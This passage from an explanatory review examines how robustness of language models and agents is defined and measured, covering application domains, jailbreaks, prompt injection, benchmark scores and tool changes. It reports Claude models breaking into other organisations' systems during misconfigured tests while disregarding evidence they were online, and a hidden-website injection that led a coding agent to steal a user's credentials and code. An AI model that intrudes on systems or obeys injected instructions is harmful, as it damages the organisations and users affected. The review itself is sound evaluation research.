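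The argument also casts doubt on ordinary performance scores, because calculating a score requires a rule for sampling test questions, and nobody can say what share of a general-purpose model's questions should be about spelling or tax law.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, similarly argued that the lack of a defined operational envelope had made it "intractable" to evaluate the safety risks of general models, because they have so many applications. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, consider it "practically impossible" to describe all the inputs such a model might receive in the way engineers describe a car's operating conditions.

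Image classifiers also need a stated application domain. The maker of a scratch detector can easily supply one, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, although someone else may be able to.

### Where a domain could come from

Suppose the supermarket chain uses a general-purpose model to answer customers' messages about bottle deposits. It can define the domain as messages in German or English that customers send through its website, with a random sample from the past year as the test set. The three-part definition then works as it does for the scratch detector. Khlaaf recommends defining the domain for each application, as do Mock and colleagues. Mock and colleagues compare this to using a model to write part of a computer program, where programmers still test the finished program against its specification. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and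 Control* (2026) suggests a similar approach for military systems, where testers can't list every possible case but could sample from a declared set of missions and conditions.

The drawback is that somebody has to do this work for every application. Mock and colleagues warn that people can build these applications so quickly that they may skip quality assurance. The results also apply only to that application, so other buyers can't use them to judge how robust the underlying model would be for a different use.

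The developer's published usage rules, which set out what customers may use the model for, could also define the application domain. Like an operational design domain, these rules set boundaries but don't specify how often each kind of input occurs, so they can't determine an average score. They also depend on people's purposes, which a prompt may not reveal. For example, a nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about lethal doses of a drug.

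Developers could also use the rules to exclude difficult or heavily regulated uses on paper while customers continue them. Draft European Commission guidelines, described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), address this by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if those materials suggest that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

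The remaining option is to measure robustness on a named set of tasks. "The model keeps 90% of its accuracy on these 1,000 questions when someone rewords them" is a definite claim, even if nobody knows what customers will ask. But evaluators must then choose and weight the tasks themselves instead of following a sampling rule, and their choices affect which model looks best. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) combined nine groups of tests using six sets of weights, including one for healthcare and one for programming assistants. Among the top 15 models, 27% of pairwise rankings reversed when the weights changed, and GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) calls tests for bias in hypothetical scenarios "partially speculative" when there is no concrete operational domain.

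A buyer who knows what the model is for should define a domain for that application. A developer comparing models before sale has to rely on named tasks and should claim robustness only on those tasks. Usage rules are most useful for deciding which requests the model should refuse.

A stated domain can also be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had never tested such a mixture of real and simulated signals in an exercise with no permitted solution. The false description doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were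 on the real internet.

### The three kinds of deviation in text

Many companies now use language models as agents, which act through tools such as web browsers and payment systems. The table gives examples for a chatbot and an agent.

| Kind | In messages to a chatbot | In an agent's surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | A question in a rare language, or a task in an unfamiliar format | A tool returns a kind of result that never appeared in testing |
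| Adversarial input | A prompt written to defeat the model's safeguards | Instructions hidden in a document or web page that the agent reads |
| Distribution shift | Different users start asking about different topics | Someone renames, adds or removes tools |

A language model is more likely than a classifier with fixed labels to have a right answer available for an out-of-distribution input. A deposit machine whose only labels are "bottle" and "can" has to mislabel a thermos flask, but a supermarket's chatbot can always write that it doesn't know or that a colleague will reply. Testers therefore need to check whether the chatbot declines to answer when it should.

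Attacks on language models differ from the standard problem for images. A jailbreak is a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards, and the right response is usually to refuse. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in the model's input, and the user is often the victim. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a case in which text hidden on a website led Google's programming agent Antigravity to steal a user's login details and code. No norm limits how much text an attacker may change in either kind of attack, so a threat model has to specify which parts of the input the attacker controls and how many attempts are allowed. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the misuse of language models to future versions of their audit scheme.

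A new law extending the bottle deposit to milk would cause two kinds of distribution shift. Customers would send more messages about milk bottles (covariate shift), and the right answer to "Can I return this milk bottle?" would change from no to yes (concept shift). Agents also depend on software that other people maintain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists timeouts, changed data formats and unfamiliar tool results among the accidental disturbances that agents should withstand.

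One example from Gardhouse and colleagues involves both distribution shift and adversarial inputs. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and an improved version did much better than the first at Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The journalists were a new population of customers, which is a distribution shift. Users in both places also found ways to exploit the agent, so some of their messages were adversarial inputs.

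Researchers don't always separate the kinds of robustness this way. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) has only two headings, adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness. It puts very long inputs under the first and hallucinations, or invented facts, under the second. However, a long document is adversarial only if someone wrote or chose it to cause a mistake, and models also invent facts in reply to ordinary questions.

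### "Unlike the training data"

Testers of the supermarket's chatbot can use past messages to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution. A message in Faroese is out-of-distribution if customers almost never send one, even if the model was trained on every Faroese newspaper.

Researchers who study a general-purpose language model have no specific application to supply a reference distribution, so they often use "out-of-distribution" to mean "unlike the training data". This is hard to check because the training data are vast and developers often don't disclose them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that a task may be new to a user but closely resemble material from the model's training.

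Deniz and colleagues' test of out-of-distribution robustness uses short texts that express a positive or negative opinion, rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or a tweet, or with typing errors added. These styles are unusual for a product review, but a model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly been trained on Shakespeare, the Bible and many typing errors, so the rewritten texts may not be out of distribution for it. The test also comes from DecodingTrust, a benchmark published in 2023, so newer models may have been trained on the test itself.

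Testers can write new questions after training has finished and keep them private. This ensures that the exact wording is new, but the questions may still follow patterns in the training data. Many buyers don't need to know whether they do. If a supermarket's customers make a lot of typing errors, the supermarket needs to know whether its chatbot still answers them correctly, and the reason is less important. Training data matter when someone claims that a model can handle things it has never encountered.

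### Whether one kind of robustness goes with another

Deniz and colleagues gave 46 tests to 121 language models, so readers can compare different kinds of robustness in the same models. One group of tests uses sentences subtly altered to cause mistakes, another uses unusual styles, and a third uses jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses for five well-known models.

| Model | Altered sentences | Unusual styles | Jailbreaks |
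|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8 | 86.5 | 99.5 |
| Grok 3 | 66.3 | 89.6 | 47.4 |
| Claude-4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 98.5 |

Across the whole study, models that scored well on altered sentences also tended to score well on unusual styles, with a correlation of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). This looks very different from the near-zero correlation between resistance to attacks and robustness to natural shifts in image classifiers. But the image researchers had first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, and Deniz and colleagues did not. Both of the language-model tests include judging whether a text is positive or negative, so a model that is good at this has an advantage in both. The scores also measure accuracy on the changed texts, rather than how much accuracy fell because of the changes.

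A buyer can't infer a model's jailbreak resistance from a good score on unusual styles. The 20 highest-ranked models all scored between 82 and 92 on unusual styles, but their jailbreak scores ranged from 47 to 99.5. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.45. This isn't good evidence that one kind of robustness harms the other, because a model with a low score on one test needs high scores elsewhere to reach the top 20, and that alone can produce a negative correlation.

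This may be partly because resisting a jailbreak usually means refusing, whereas the other two tests require a correct answer. Deniz and colleagues found that models with higher jailbreak-resistance scores tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. A claim of jailbreak resistance should therefore include the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

Resistance to one type of jailbreak is also weak evidence of resistance to another. In the jailbreak tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 47 points, compared with 13.6 points in the tests of unusual styles.

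Automated scoring adds further uncertainty. Other language models usually judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that these judges become unreliable when attacks produce strange or distorted answers. Averaging several judges' scores did not make them clearly agree with human ratings. Deniz and colleagues checked their results with two general-purpose judges, which agreed almost perfectly with each other, but both could have made the same mistakes. All the tests are in English, and developers have since released successors to several of the models.

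### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that longer reasoning made two early OpenAI reasoning models more resistant to a variety of attacks, without adversarial training. In many cases, the attacks' success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were important exceptions.

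Later experiments show that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested open-weight models with different limits on the length of their reasoning. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), QwQ-32B's resistance to attempts to extract its confidential instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to prompt injection also generally improved, but responses to harmful requests did not improve significantly. This may be because reasoning can reveal a conflict between injected instructions and the user's, whereas a plainly harmful request contains no such conflict.

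Longer reasoning also did little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacked images fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time, and 39% with the longest reasoning tested. They suggest that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. The model has to interpret an image correctly before it can reason about it, and an attack can prevent that.

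They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. One version had little or no adversarial training, one had some and one had extensive training. Each picture contained an insulting sentence, and an attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the sentence. After 300 steps of the attack, the loss for the version with extensive training was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. The instruction made almost no difference for the version with some training (7.0 and 7.2), and it did not stop the attack on the version with little or no training. A separate reasoning model likewise gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained the part that processes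 images to resist attacks.

None of these experiments varied reasoning length on unfamiliar tasks without an attacker, so they can't show whether longer reasoning helps equally on those tasks. McDonald and colleagues note that longer reasoning has brought models to human expert level on various benchmarks, but difficult questions may still be of a familiar kind. If their hypothesis also applies without attackers, longer reasoning should help with new combinations of familiar elements but do little for a message in a language the model can't read.

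The way a model learns to reason can also damage its robustness. Deniz and colleagues tested a small Llama 3.1 model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It scored 2.6 on altered sentences, while the original Llama model scored 56.9. Random guessing would score far higher than 2.6 on questions with two or three possible answers, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Another method of training on a model's outputs did much less damage, which suggests that the problem lies in the training method rather than in reasoning itself.

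### Agents whose tools change

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's robustness as the share of its accuracy that it retains after a change, counting any improvement as 100%. The changes are tool faults, altered data formats or tool names, and reworded instructions. The overall robustness score averages the results for these three, so it can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

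The researchers tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. But besides robustness, the reliability measure includes how consistently an agent behaves and how well it predicts its own failures, which the researchers consider the most urgent problems. They did not test attacks, so their results can't show whether agents that cope with faulty tools also resist prompt injection.

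In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested how the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B handles changes to its tools. They added outdated examples to the tools' descriptions, renamed fields and offered extra tools with similar descriptions, but didn't change what the original tools do. In a test with 300 conversations and mild changes, the model made mistakes on 22 requests that it had handled correctly before the changes. In another with 200 single requests and stronger changes, it made 45 such mistakes. The extra tools caused most of the mistakes, probably because the model had to choose between tools that looked alike.

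Most of these mistakes were easy to repair. A program checked each of the model's requests against the tool's current description and reported any errors to the model, which corrected 19 of the 22 mistakes and 33 of the 45. Running the same request again without this feedback raised accuracy in the second test by only two percentage points. The researchers designed the changes themselves, but six of the 11 real software updates they examined involved the same kinds of changes.

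The repair program can only correct mistakes that it can detect. In this study, 65 of the 67 mistakes were incomplete or invalid requests, which a program can detect. Wrong information from a tool is harder to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites work by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible but wrong values from tools far less often than explicit error messages. If the supermarket's price tool switched from cents to euros, the chatbot might read 0.25 euros as 0.25 cents and offer a customer that amount for a plastic bottle without flagging the error.
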